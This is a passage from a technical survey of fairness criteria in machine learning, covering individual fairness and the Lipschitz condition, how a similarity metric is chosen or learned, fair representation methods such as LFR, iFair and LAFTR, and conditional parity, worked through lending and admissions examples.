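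The distances within a cluster may not be exactly zero, so the lender could treat people in the same cluster slightly differently. If the distances allowed a difference of 5 percentage points, the lender could favour the protected group by that much in both clusters. People with high scores could then have a chance of getting a loan about 6 percentage points higher than people with low scores in the same group.

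Without parity, the lender can use the scores, but so can the hostile lender described earlier, which shows an insulting advertisement to everyone with a low score. The Lipschitz condition does not prevent this, because it limits how much people's chances of seeing each advertisement can differ, not what the advertisement contains. Even if the clusters were only 0.5 apart, the hostile lender could show the insulting advertisement to half the people with low scores. That would drive away 45% of the protected group and 5% of everyone else, compared with 90% and 10% when everyone with a low score sees it.

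Dwork and colleagues respond by keeping parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition between the groups while preserving it within each.

### Who chooses the metric

Everything above assumes that a metric is available, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying that assumption one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, the metric would capture how similar people truly are. If it can't, they would accept society's best approximation, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and they note that lenders and colleges already use implicit metrics, such as credit scores.

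Ben-David and colleagues object that the definition "outsources" the hard part of defining fairness to the search for a suitable similarity function. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that the similarity of two people is an "essentially contested construct", with several reasonable meanings that depend on context, and that papers on individual fairness often play this down. The choice of similarity function matters in the lending example, where changing one distance from 0.5 to 1 doubles the parity gap that counts as fair.

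A poor choice of metric can also make the requirement empty. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* argues that individual fairness gives very weak protection for some metrics and sets of features. In the extreme case, a metric that puts every pair of people at distance 1 allows any classifier.

A machine learning model could help avoid arbitrary choices by finding the features that best predict repayment, which would then be used to define the distances. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, raises two problems with this. The model may itself be unfair, and testing it for individual fairness would require another metric, and so on without end. Several models can also be equally accurate while relying on different features. Two applicants might then be nearly identical according to one model and far apart according to another, with no principled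 reason to prefer either model.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest letting people help choose the metric that applies to them. Eva objects that someone with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a metric that ignores racial bias. The classifier would then count as fair to that person even if other metrics showed mistreatment.

Eva concludes that a usable criterion needs a general procedure for finding the right metric for every task. This standard may be too strict. No theory shows that 80% is the right threshold for the four-fifths rule, but agencies could still adopt it publicly and employers could plan around it. A regulator could similarly set a metric for mortgage lending without setting one for every other decision.

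Eva's own criterion, base rate tracking, compares groups instead of individuals, so it needs no similarity metric. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the lending example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give averages of 0.62 and 0.34, which differ by 28 points, as the base rates do. But the criterion requires outcome data, and any bias in those data affects it. It also misses a swap between a good and a bad applicant from the same group, because the group's average does not change. Eva admits this and recommends adding other group criteria, such as equal error rates. These would catch many such swaps, but they also constrain only averages. A swap between two people from the same group who would both repay leaves every error rate unchanged, even if only one of them has F.

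Two people are enough to prove a violation of individual fairness but not of parity, an advantage that Ben-David and colleagues make precise. A rejected applicant can point to one similar person who did much better. However, the Lipschitz condition does not show which of the two was mistreated. If one applicant has a 90% chance of acceptance and a nearly identical one has 70%, the first may have received too much or the second too little. Ben-David and colleagues therefore argue that a definition of individual fairness should also rank the outcomes and specify who has been mistreated.

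### Learning the metric from human judgements

Researchers have recently tried to build metrics by questioning people. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a fair-minded arbiter who is similar to whom. The method measures distances from a few representative individuals and then generalises to people the arbiter has not seen, which keeps the number of questions low. However, the arbiter must sometimes say numerically how far apart two people are, and must answer simpler comparisons without error.

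Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need only questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", and they allow for mistakes. They assume that an expert is more likely to answer correctly when the difference is large:

P(expert chooses j) = exp(d²(i, k)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

If the squared distance is 1 to j and 2 to k, the expert chooses j 73% of the time. Olson and colleagues also assume that d is a Mahalanobis distance, which is an ordinary straight-line distance after weighting and combining the features. The method first makes a rough estimate of all the pairwise distances from the answers, then adjusts the weights step by step to fit the answers better. Without the rough estimate, the second stage could settle on the wrong weights. They prove that, under their assumptions,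 the result approaches the true metric as the numbers of people and steps grow.

They then tested whether a classifier trained to be fair under the learned metric was also fair under the true one. For each person, they looked for someone similar on whom the classifier did much worse, and compared the two errors. On two artificial datasets and three real ones, covering employment, credit card default and diabetes, the results under the two metrics differed by less than 1%.

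The test shows that the method can recover a metric when one exists, but the researchers invented both the true metrics and the experts' answers. With 120 people and half of all possible questions, the method received more than 800,000 answers. No real panel could supply that many, and the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a few hundred.

A more basic problem is that real experts may share a prejudice. Fleisher argues that averaging many answers removes random mistakes but not systematic bias. If most loan officers regard applicants with foreign accents as less similar to good borrowers, asking more officers only makes the learned metric reproduce that view more exactly. Olson and colleagues simulated experts who made only random mistakes, so their results do not address shared bias. Fleisher suggests using group criteria to check for such bias, because a prejudice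 that is invisible in single comparisons can show up in the totals.

Other current work tries to use less information about similarity or to verify the condition more rigorously. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks of people in which similarity is known for only some pairs. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) lists recent methods that train neural networks with provable guarantees of individual fairness, though these guarantees are only as good as the similarity metric they rely on.

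### The moral judgement inside the metric

Even an unbiased panel would have to decide which differences are fair to consider. Fleisher compares two universities. The first trains a model on its past admissions, and the model learns to rank White applicants higher because they are more successful there, as Black students face racism on campus and in the job market. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and less access to preparation, so a Black applicant who scores 1250 counts as similar to a White applicant who scores 1400. Each university can construct a metric under which its policy treats similar people similarly. Distinguishing the two policies requires a prior moral judgement about the use of race, which the Lipschitz condition does not provide.

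Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness without circularity. It can still be useful, because a metric records many separate judgements about fairness in one place, and the Lipschitz condition then identifies decisions that are inconsistent with them. Publishing the metric also lets others criticise those judgements, whereas a bank that reports only its selection rates need not disclose them.

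A second objection is that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats them all alike, but Fleisher thinks capable applicants could rightly call this unfair. Ben-David and colleagues would call such a rejection wrong rather than unfair, because they hold that fairness always involves a comparison with others. Fleisher finds this kind of reply unconvincing, partly because on many accounts fairness also requires that a decision have an adequate justification. Whichever view is right, the objection is no reason to prefer parity, because a college that rejects everyone also satisfies parity.

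Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and scores 20 points higher, but the committee still cannot decide. Fleisher takes this indecision to mean that the two applicants are equally far from an ideal one, both before and after the retest. But the higher score must bring Claire closer to the ideal. No distances can satisfy both conditions, so Fleisher concludes that no metric can represent the committee's values.

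This argument works against a single score of merit, but it is less convincing against a similarity metric. A distance measures how much two people differ, and two applicants can differ from an ideal in different ways and by slightly different amounts without either being better. Dwork and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a credit score looks like a measure of quality because it has only one dimension, and that this interpretation becomes unclear when a metric combines several attributes. The committee could set a small distance between Bridget and Claire and a smaller one between Claire's two applications, then give all three similar chances. It would still have to decide how much charity work and science prizes count, so the earlier problem of moral judgement remains.

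### Whether the conflict with parity is only apparent

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that people who seem to disagree about individual and group fairness usually disagree about why groups differ. Each view of why they differ has both an individual and a group fairness criterion that match it.

| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
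|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on the features as recorded | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric that adjusts features by group | Statistical parity |

For example, an admissions office might conclude that adversity lowers one group's test scores by 100 points on average. It could then treat an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. Someone who complained of losing a place to a person with a lower score would be disputing the adjustment. Dwork and colleagues had considered such adjustments, and suggested looking for a new metric that stays as close as possible to the original but gives the two groups a small earthmover distance.

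In the lending example, suppose F is a long credit history. Of the 80 people in group b who lack one, 40 lack it only because local banks refused to open accounts for them. If the lender can identify these 40, it can adjust the metric to put them at distance 0 from people with F. Each group then has 60 people who count as having F, so the earthmover distance is 0 and every individually fair classifier satisfies parity.

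If the lender cannot tell who the 40 are, the adjustment achieves less. The adjusted metric could place everyone in group b without F at distance 0.5 from people with F and 0.5 from people in group a without F. The group-aware rule that reached parity at 60%, with a lottery only for people in group b without F, would then be individually fair. But the earthmover distance would still be 0.4, so the adjusted metric would permit parity without guaranteeing it.

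Binns is persuasive about the source of many disputes, but the conflict remains after people settle on a metric. If they agree that F is a legitimate reason for different treatment and that group a has it more often, a lender who acts on F can satisfy parity only by treating similar people differently. The table also oversimplifies unjust causes. In the medical case from Hertweck and colleagues, injustice caused the difference between the groups, but enforcing parity would only have harmed patients.

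Binns adds that individual fairness does not fully treat people as individuals, and regards it as a kind of group fairness in which the groups are very small. A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features. In the lending example, all 80 people with F have the same chance of a loan, although 8 of them would default, and someone who looked into each case might find out which.

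### Similarity when values are missing

The bank can compare people only on what it knows, so missing values can change who counts as similar. In the earlier example, the bank's metric divides the difference in income by 100,000, so the true distance between an applicant who earns 30,000 and one who earns 100,000 is 0.7. If both leave the income box blank and the bank fills in the average of the stated incomes, 46,500, their recorded distance is 0, and the Lipschitz condition requires the bank to give them the same chance of a loan.

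Imputation can also make people who are alike look different. If two applicants both earn 30,000 but only one states it, the true distance between them is 0 and the recorded distance is 0.165. The bank could give the applicant who left the box blank a chance of approval 16.5 percentage points higher, and an auditor using the recorded data would find nothing wrong.

Using a missingness indicator avoids inventing an income but can put people further apart. Suppose the metric sets a distance of 0.5 between anyone who left the income box blank and anyone who filled it in. Two people who both earn 60,000 can then have chances that differ by 50 percentage points because one of them skipped the question. In the earlier example, 10% of group a and 50% of group b left the box blank. Even if incomes are distributed identically in both groups, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.4 × 0.5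 = 0.2, so an individually fair bank can have a parity gap of 20 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues worry that the choice of imputation method may arbitrarily decide what happens to an individual. They compare this to cases where an equally accurate model would have given someone a better result, which makes the actual decision hard to justify to that person. The Lipschitz condition offers some protection against this. When the bank with a sharp threshold filled in missing incomes with the average, 46,500, instead of the most common income, 30,000, all 60 incomplete applications went from refusal to acceptance. Under an individually fair classifier with the income metric, the same change would move each applicant's probability of acceptance by at most 16.5 percentage points, provided the bank did not retrain the classifier.

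A cautious bank might allow for every income that a person with a blank could have by using the smallest possible distance between applicants. That distance is always 0 between a person with a blank and anyone who answered, because their incomes could be the same. The bank would then have to treat each person with a blank like every person without one, and therefore treat everyone alike. To avoid this, it has to make an assumption about the missing values. A separate distance for blanks is easier to defend if a blank means "never borrowed" than if the bank's own form caused people to skip the question.

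Most methods for missing data do not address this problem. Jeong and colleagues analysed imputation only under group criteria and left individual fairness to future work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that training a separate model for each cluster of missing-value patterns may give someone a worse result than another cluster's model would have. They also ask whether a classifier should make any decision about people with very many missing values. A bank could refer such applicants to a loan officer, but a referral is also an outcome, so under the Lipschitz condition two similar people would need similar chances of being referred, even if only one had filled in the form.

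## The first repairs: transport between groups and learned representations

When two groups differ in relevant features, a bank that has to satisfy both parity and individual fairness must treat almost everyone alike. *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork and colleagues, offers a compromise called "fair affirmative action". It enforces parity but applies the Lipschitz condition, which requires similar chances for similar people, only within each group. Similar people from different groups may be treated differently, though the method is designed to keep that difference small.

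### Matching one group to the other

The method has four steps.

1. Give each member x of the protected group a probability distribution μ_x over the members of the other group, who serve as x's counterparts. On average, these distributions must cover the other group evenly, and similar members must have similar distributions. Among the distributions that qualify, choose those with the smallest average distance between people and their counterparts.
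2. Add the losses together. If L(y, o) is the loss when person y receives outcome o, each member y of the other group now also carries the losses of the people matched to them: L′(y, o) = L(y, o) + Σ_x μ_x(y) L(x, o).
3. Solve the linear program from the previous section for the other group alone, using L′. This gives each member y a distribution over outcomes, ν(y).
4. Combine the two mappings. Members of the other group keep ν(y), and each protected member gets the average over their counterparts: M(x) = Σ_y μ_x(y) ν(y).

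In the lending example, let group b be the protected group, and let the distance between two people be 0 if both or neither have the feature F, and 1 otherwise. The 20 people with F in group b match people with F in group a. Group a has 60 people with F, so the remaining 40 must match people without F in group b. There are 80 people without F in group b, and because they are all at distance 0 from each other, they must all have the same distribution over counterparts. Each therefore has an even chance of a counterpart with F.

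| | People | Counterparts in group a | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, with F | 60 | | 100% |
| Group a, without F | 40 | | 0% |
| Group b, with F | 20 | all with F | 100% |
| Group b, without F | 80 | half with F, half without | 50% |

The last column counts each wrong decision as a loss of 1. Each person with F in group a is matched with one person from group b, who has F with probability one third, and the bank adds their losses together. Lending to both leads to 0.67 mistakes on average and refusing both leads to 1.33, so the bank lends. When the person in group a doesn't have F, lending to both leads to 1.6 mistakes on average and refusing both leads to 0.4, so the bank refuses. The bank lends to 60% of each group, and its accuracy is 72%, the highest that a group-aware bank can achieve under parity with F alone.

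### What the method guarantees

Parity holds because the counterparts cover group a evenly, so the average decision is the same in both groups. If the counterparts cover group a only up to an error of ε, the parity gap is at most ε. The linear program enforces the Lipschitz condition within group a, and the condition also holds within group b because people with similar counterparts get similar averages.

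Between the groups, Dwork and colleagues prove a weaker result, their Proposition 4.2. For each protected person x, find the largest amount by which the condition fails against anyone in the other group. The average of these amounts is no greater than the average distance between people and their counterparts:

average over x of max_y [D(M(x), M(y)) − d(x, y)] ≤ average distance to counterparts.

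The proof uses the triangle inequality. The treatment of x is an average of the treatments of its counterparts z. Each z is in the same group as y, so the treatments of z and y differ by at most d(z, y), which is at most d(z, x) + d(x, y).

In the lending example, the average distance to counterparts is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. People with F in group b cause no violation. The 80% of group b without F have a 50% chance of a loan, while people without F in group a have none, so the violation is 0.5. The average violation across group b is therefore 0.4, exactly the limit. All 40 people without F in group a can still complain that equally qualified people in group b had a better chance.

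The average distance to counterparts can be larger than the earthmover distance between the groups. If people with and without F were only 0.3 apart, the earthmover distance would be 0.12. But the matching in the table would then break the Lipschitz condition within group b, because people with F would have a counterpart with F 100% of the time and people without F only 50% of the time. The closest shares that the condition permits are 84% and 54%, which raise the average distance to 0.139.

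### Why the matching matters

A simpler method would be to impose parity on the linear program and drop the Lipschitz condition between groups. Dwork and colleagues prefer matching because it protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a bank deliberately picks poor borrowers from the protected group. Under the simpler method, a hostile bank could lend to everyone with F in group a. In group b, it could refuse everyone with F and give each of the 80 people without F a 75% chance of a loan. Both selection rates would be 60%, and the Lipschitz condition would hold within each group. Matching prevents this because it treats people with F the same in both groups.

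However, matching also limits an honest bank. Suppose again that the bank gains 18 on a repaid loan and loses 82 on a default. Under the simpler method, it could lend to 20 people with F in each group and earn 320. With matching, each loan to someone with F in group a comes with an average of one loan in group b, and two-thirds of those group b loans go to people without F. Each pair of loans loses about 31 on average, so the bank would lend to nobody, which is the most extreme form of levelling down.

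Dwork and colleagues also allow a version without step 2, in which the bank has no say in decisions about the protected group. They suggest it for cases where the bank knows little about that group or has discriminated against it. Under this version, the bank would lend to everyone with F in group a, and the matching loans in group b would leave it with a total loss of 1,840.

The matching also depends on how accurately the metric measures distances between groups. In the earlier recruitment example, the most talented students study economics in group a and engineering in group b. A metric that compares only degree subjects would match economists with economists at distance 0, and the organisation would still pass over group b's talented engineers. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between groups may be less reliable than comparisons within them, and may need human judgement.

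### Learned fair representations

Zemel and colleagues set out to fix two weaknesses in this framework. It requires someone to supply the metric, and its solution does not extend to new people. In their method, learned fair representations (LFR), an impartial party converts each person's record into a new representation that hides group membership. A vendor, such as a bank, then builds its classifier from these representations alone.

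According to the slides of a 2023 talk, Zemel and colleagues first tried to train one function to encode people's records while others tried to recover the record and the group from the result. This proved unstable, so they turned to a simpler design based on prototypes. A prototype is an artificial person, v_k, with a value for every feature. Each real person x is assigned to the K prototypes with probabilities that fall with distance:

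P(Z = k ∣ x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)).

This formula is called a softmax. With two prototypes at distances 0 and 2, for example, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

Let M_nk be the probability that person n is assigned to prototype k. Each prototype also has a number w_k between 0 and 1, which is its predicted chance of a positive outcome. A person's prediction is the weighted average ŷ_n = Σ_k M_nk w_k, and the weighted average of the prototypes themselves, x̂_n = Σ_k M_nk v_k, is a reconstruction of the person's record. Training chooses the prototypes and the numbers w_k to minimise

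L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y,

where the developer sets the weights A_z, A_x and A_y. The three terms are

- L_z = Σ_k |M_k⁺ − M_k⁻|, where M_k⁺ and M_k⁻ are the average probabilities of prototype k in the protected group and among everyone else. This term penalises departures from parity.
- L_x = Σ_n (x_n − x̂_n)², which penalises the loss of information about people's records.
- L_y = −Σ_n [y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n)], which penalises wrong predictions.

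None of these terms directly compares the groups' predictions, but parity over prototypes makes the average predictions equal. The average prediction is Σ_k w_k M_k⁺ in the protected group and Σ_k w_k M_k⁻ among everyone else, so the two are equal if M_k⁺ = M_k⁻ for every prototype. If the match is only approximate, the averages differ by at most half of L_z, because every w_k lies between 0 and 1.

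### The 2013 experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on German Credit, on Adult and on the records of 147,473 patients from the Heritage Health Prize, a competition to predict hospital stays. The protected attribute was sex in Adult and age in the other two. They compared LFR with ordinary logistic regression and two existing fairness methods, one that changed labels in the training data and one that added a penalty for unfairness. They chose each method's settings on separate validation data, either to minimise the gap between groups or to maximise accuracy minus that gap.

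They report that LFR achieved very small gaps with fairly high accuracy on all three datasets. On Adult, the average probability of any one prototype differed between the sexes by at most 0.0027. With ten prototypes, differences of that size could produce a gap of at most 1.4 percentage points in average predictions.

Zemel and colleagues also tried to predict group membership from the representations. Accuracy fell towards 0.5, which they treat as the accuracy of random guessing. But about two thirds of the people in the Adult dataset are men, so always guessing "man" is right about two thirds of the time. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) found that, by this measure, the methods it tested hid membership only slightly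 better than the original data did.

A last experiment tested whether a vendor could use the representations for a different task. Zemel and colleagues removed age from Adult, trained LFR to predict income, then used the assignment probabilities to predict age. Compared with predictions from the original features, accuracy was less than 7% lower and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller. The proof above makes the smaller gap less surprising, because the new predictor was linear, meaning that it only added up weighted probabilities, and the proof covers all such predictors.

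### Thresholds can undo parity

A bank usually needs a yes-or-no decision, and groups with equal average predictions can still have different selection rates. Suppose there are two prototypes, with w = 1 for the first and w = 0 for the second. A person's score is then the probability of being assigned to the first prototype.

| | Scores | Average | Loans at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in group a | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 of 2 |
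| Two people in group b | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 of 2 |

L_z is zero, but the selection rates are 100% and 50%. (A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, but it can come arbitrarily close.) Parity would hold if the bank granted loans at random, with each applicant's probability equal to their score.

Zemel and colleagues describe their measure of discrimination as a difference in the proportion of positive classifications, but their formula averages the predictions ŷ. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) distinguishes this gap in average predictions from the parity gap in classifications made with a threshold, and proves that the gap in average predictions can never exceed the parity gap averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. In the example, the gap in average predictions is zero and the average parity gap is 40 points. The paper proposes alternative measures that are zero only if parity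 holds at every threshold. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) constrains the parity gap only at a threshold of 0.5.

The example also shows a privacy problem. A vendor who sees the assignment probabilities can tell the groups apart perfectly, because only people in group a have a score of 0.6. Zemel and colleagues' proof is about each group's average probabilities, which can match even if no one in one group has the same probabilities as anyone in the other.

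### Measuring consistency

To measure individual fairness, Zemel and colleagues introduced a score called consistency. It compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for their k nearest neighbours, and a score of 1 means that there is no difference. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) gives the formula as

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i |f(x_i) − (1/k) Σ_z f(z)|,

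where z runs over the neighbours of x_i. The formula printed in 2013 adds up the neighbours' predictions without dividing by k inside the absolute value. With ten neighbours, a classifier that predicted 1 for everyone would then score only 0.1, while one that predicted 0 for everyone would score 1.

In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) mention fixing a "minor bug" in the formula. Their version is stricter because it compares each person with every neighbour separately and then averages the differences, instead of comparing the person with the neighbours' average. If someone has a prediction of 0.5, and half of their neighbours have 0 and half have 1, the original formula gives a difference of zero, while theirs gives 0.5. Waller and co-authors, cited in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, similarly worry that averaging can hide unfairness to individuals,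 and also that the result depends heavily on the choice of metric.

In the lending example, suppose that each applicant's neighbours are all the other applicants with the same value of F. A rule that lends to everyone with F and nobody else scores 1, and so does a rule that lends to nobody. The rule from fair affirmative action scores about 0.87, because it gives people without F different chances of a loan in the two groups.

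A constant classifier always gets a perfect consistency score, so consistency means little without a measure of accuracy. When Lahoti and colleagues tuned LFR on Adult for the highest consistency, it scored 1.00, but its AUC for predicting income was 0.51, barely better than chance. LFR also had the best consistency on all three datasets in 2013, which Zemel and colleagues attribute to the term that preserves information about people's records. Part of the reason may be that the prototypes pull predictions towards each other.

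*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) extends the measure by calculating a separate figure for each person, giving more similar neighbours more weight, and adding the differences to the training objective as a penalty. This penalty still favours constant predictions, so the objective must also reward accuracy.

### Different distances for different groups

LFR learns how much each feature counts towards the distance:

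d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)².

Zemel and colleagues use one set of weights α for the protected group and another for everyone else. This helps when the same degree indicates different things in the two groups, as in the recruitment example. On the Adult dataset, the weight on "never married" differed most between the sexes and was higher for women.

The disadvantage of using different feature weights for each group is that two people with identical records can get different predictions. Suppose there is one feature and two prototypes, one with a value of 1 and w = 1, the other with a value of 0 and w = 0. An applicant with a value of 1 gets a prediction of 0.73 if the feature's weight is 1, but 0.95 if it is 3. A bank that used a weight of 1 for one group and 3 for the other would treat two equal applicants differently because of their group.

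Even with the same weights for everyone, LFR encourages individual fairness but does not guarantee it, because it does not enforce the Lipschitz condition. The softmax gives similar people similar probabilities if the weights are small, but if they are large it assigns almost everyone to their nearest prototype. Two similar people on either side of a boundary between prototypes could then receive very different predictions.

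### iFair: dropping parity

Lahoti and colleagues argue that LFR tries to achieve too many aims at once. Their method, iFair, also uses prototypes but drops both the parity term and the prediction term. It minimises

λ Σ_i ‖x_i − x̃_i‖² + μ Σ_i,j [d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x_i*, x_j*)]²,

where x̃ is the new representation of a person and x* is the original record without the protected attributes. The first part preserves information, and the second keeps people as far apart as their unprotected features make them. The method does not need group labels for training, so a bank that has never recorded race could use it, although the bank could not then check the parity gap directly.

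In a test on 100 artificial people, Lahoti and colleagues changed who belonged to the protected group and kept the other features fixed. This hardly altered the iFair representations but markedly changed those from LFR. The iFair classifiers were more accurate and more consistent, while LFR did better on parity.

The results on real data are less clear. The table gives the figures for Adult, with parity gaps in percentage points.

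| Method and tuning | Accuracy | AUC | Consistency | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 19 |
| LFR, tuned for AUC and consistency | 78% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 26 |
| iFair, tuned for AUC and consistency | 78% | 0.65 | 0.93 | 15 |
| LFR, tuned for consistency only | 76% | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1 |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair is significantly better than LFR on individual fairness and at least as useful. On Adult, however, iFair's consistency is only 0.01 higher than LFR's, and its AUC is much lower. LFR's parity gap of 26 points is larger than the gap with the original data, but this should not count heavily against LFR, because parity played no part in the tuning. It does show that a developer cannot assume that a "fair representation" reduces the parity gap.

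iFair does not guarantee parity, so Lahoti and colleagues suggest enforcing it afterwards if the law requires it. They tried this on two ranking tasks, job candidates and Airbnb listings, by re-ordering the results until the top ten contained a chosen share of the protected group.

### Training against an adversary

Other researchers returned to an approach that Zemel and colleagues had found unstable. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) trains an encoder to produce representations that are useful for prediction, while a second model, the adversary, is trained to predict the group from them. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues extended this into a method called LAFTR and proved an upper bound on the parity gap that depends on the adversary's success.

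LAFTR has an encoder, a classifier, an adversary and an optional decoder that reconstructs the original record. All but the adversary are trained together to keep prediction and reconstruction errors low and the adversary's score low. The adversary then takes a turn to raise its score, and the two sides alternate. For parity, the score is

share of group a identified correctly + share of group b identified correctly − 1.

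Guessing at random gives a score of 0, and identifying everyone's group correctly gives 1. Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary scores at least as high as the parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation, because an adversary can copy the classifier. In the lending example, a classifier that lends to exactly the people with F accepts 60% of group a and 20% of group b, a parity gap of 0.4. An adversary that guesses "group a" for everyone accepted and "group b" for everyone refused correctly identifies 60% of group a and 80% of group b. Its score is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4, so the best adversary scores at least 0.4.

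Unlike the proof for LFR, this result covers decisions made with a threshold. In the earlier example with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 against 1.0 and 0.2, the best adversary would score 1, revealing the problem. The guarantee protects against both a vendor who wants to discriminate and one who cares only about accuracy.

But the guarantee depends on the best possible adversary, and developers can train only a particular one. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a vendor with a more powerful model may be able to recover the group. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) found that new classifiers trained on LAFTR's representations identified the protected group with 100% accuracy, even when the penalty during training was strong. Perfect identification raises the theorem's limit on the parity gap to 100 points, the largest gap possible. A vendor's classifier may still have a small gap,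 but the representation does not guarantee it.

### How much group information remains

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran the largest test of these methods. They trained eight, including LFR and an adversarial one, on six datasets, varying the weight given to fairness. They then used automated machine learning, which searches through many types of model, to predict group membership from each representation.

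The methods were about equally good at making fair decisions, and more weight on fairness generally reduced the gaps. The representations differed much more in how well group membership could be predicted from them. When a method added randomness or rounded its values coarsely, the accuracy of these predictions fell towards chance as the weight on fairness increased. With LFR, the adversarial method and two others, membership often remained predictable. Cerrato and colleagues point out that decisions can look fair in such cases because the final classifier is weak.

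They also offer a theoretical explanation. If every layer of a neural network is one-to-one, so that different inputs give different outputs, the representation contains exactly as much information about the group as the original data. The theorem is narrower than they suggest, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be one-to-one for all possible inputs. But such a layer is usually one-to-one on a finite set of records, which may be enough for a powerful model to recover the group.

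Cerrato and colleagues obtained their LFR result with the version in the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which returns the same continuous values for a person each time, although they read the original paper as assigning people to prototypes at random. But Zemel and colleagues also passed the assignment probabilities to the new predictor in their own transfer test, so the weakness is not limited to the toolkit's version.

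The impartial party could instead draw one prototype for each person and tell the vendor only which one it was. If both groups are equally likely to get each prototype, any decision based on the prototype alone satisfies parity. In the example with two prototypes, a bank that lends to everyone who draws the first would lend to 60% of each group on average. But applicants with a score of 0.6 would depend on a lottery, and the bank would know less about each applicant.

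*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that a representation that removes the group information an ordinary model would use must reduce performance if new data follow the same distribution as the training data. This is another form of the accuracy loss that parity causes, and it may be acceptable if the training data are biased.

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) allows a representation to contain limited information about a person's group, measured by mutual information. The limit has to be very small to keep selection rates close. If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 55% and 45%, the decision contains only about 0.007 bits of information about a person's group, but the parity gap is 10 percentage points.

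## Later repairs: conditional parity, subgroup parity and order-preserving adjustment

Fair affirmative action matches people across groups, and learned representations are designed to hide group membership. Later researchers have instead changed which people are compared for parity, or adjusted the scores of a trained model.

### Conditional parity

Conditional parity requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on certain factors, L, that count as legitimate grounds for the decision:

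P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ L = l, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ L = l, A = b) for every value l.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, point out that men in the Adult dataset earn more than women on average but also work longer hours, 42.4 a week compared with 36.4. Equal average pay would therefore mean paying men less than women who work the same hours. They use an invented university to show how much of a parity gap such a factor can explain.

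| | Medicine | Computer science | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 120 of 800 (15%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 19% |
| Men | 50 of 200 (25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 41% |

Part of the 22-point parity gap arises because most women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into. If each programme admitted both sexes at the average of its rates for women and men, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, the two programmes together would still admit 24% of women and 36% of men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 come from unequal treatment within programmes.

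This division depends on what the fair rate in each programme would have been. Pooling all applicants gives rates of 17% and 43%, and the programme then explains almost 16 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooling because most applicants to medicine are women, so bias against women has lowered medicine's overall rate. They alter or resample the training data within each programme to remove only the unexplained part. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) reports that methods enforcing plain parity overcorrect and start to discriminate in reverse.

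In the lending example, the original rule satisfies conditional parity if F is legitimate. The bank lends to everyone with F and nobody without it, in both groups, so F explains the whole 40-point gap. The group-aware rule that reached plain parity at 60% fails conditional parity, because it accepts half the people without F in group b and none in group a. A bank can satisfy both plain and conditional parity only by ignoring F.

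### Who decides what is legitimate

The main objection to conditional parity is that the choice of legitimate variables, L, can determine whether a decision rule passes. Suppose a bank lends to everyone in the south of the town and nobody in the north. It accepts 80% of group a and 40% of group b, but this redlining satisfies conditional parity exactly if address counts as legitimate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) notes that the criterion imposes no constraint if every variable is legitimate.

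A short list of legitimate factors has the opposite weakness. If education is the only one, a bank can satisfy conditional parity while choosing the best borrowers in group a and the worst in group b at each level of education. *Machine learning fairness notions* therefore warns that conditional parity gives a decision-maker a tool for the self-fulfilling prophecy.

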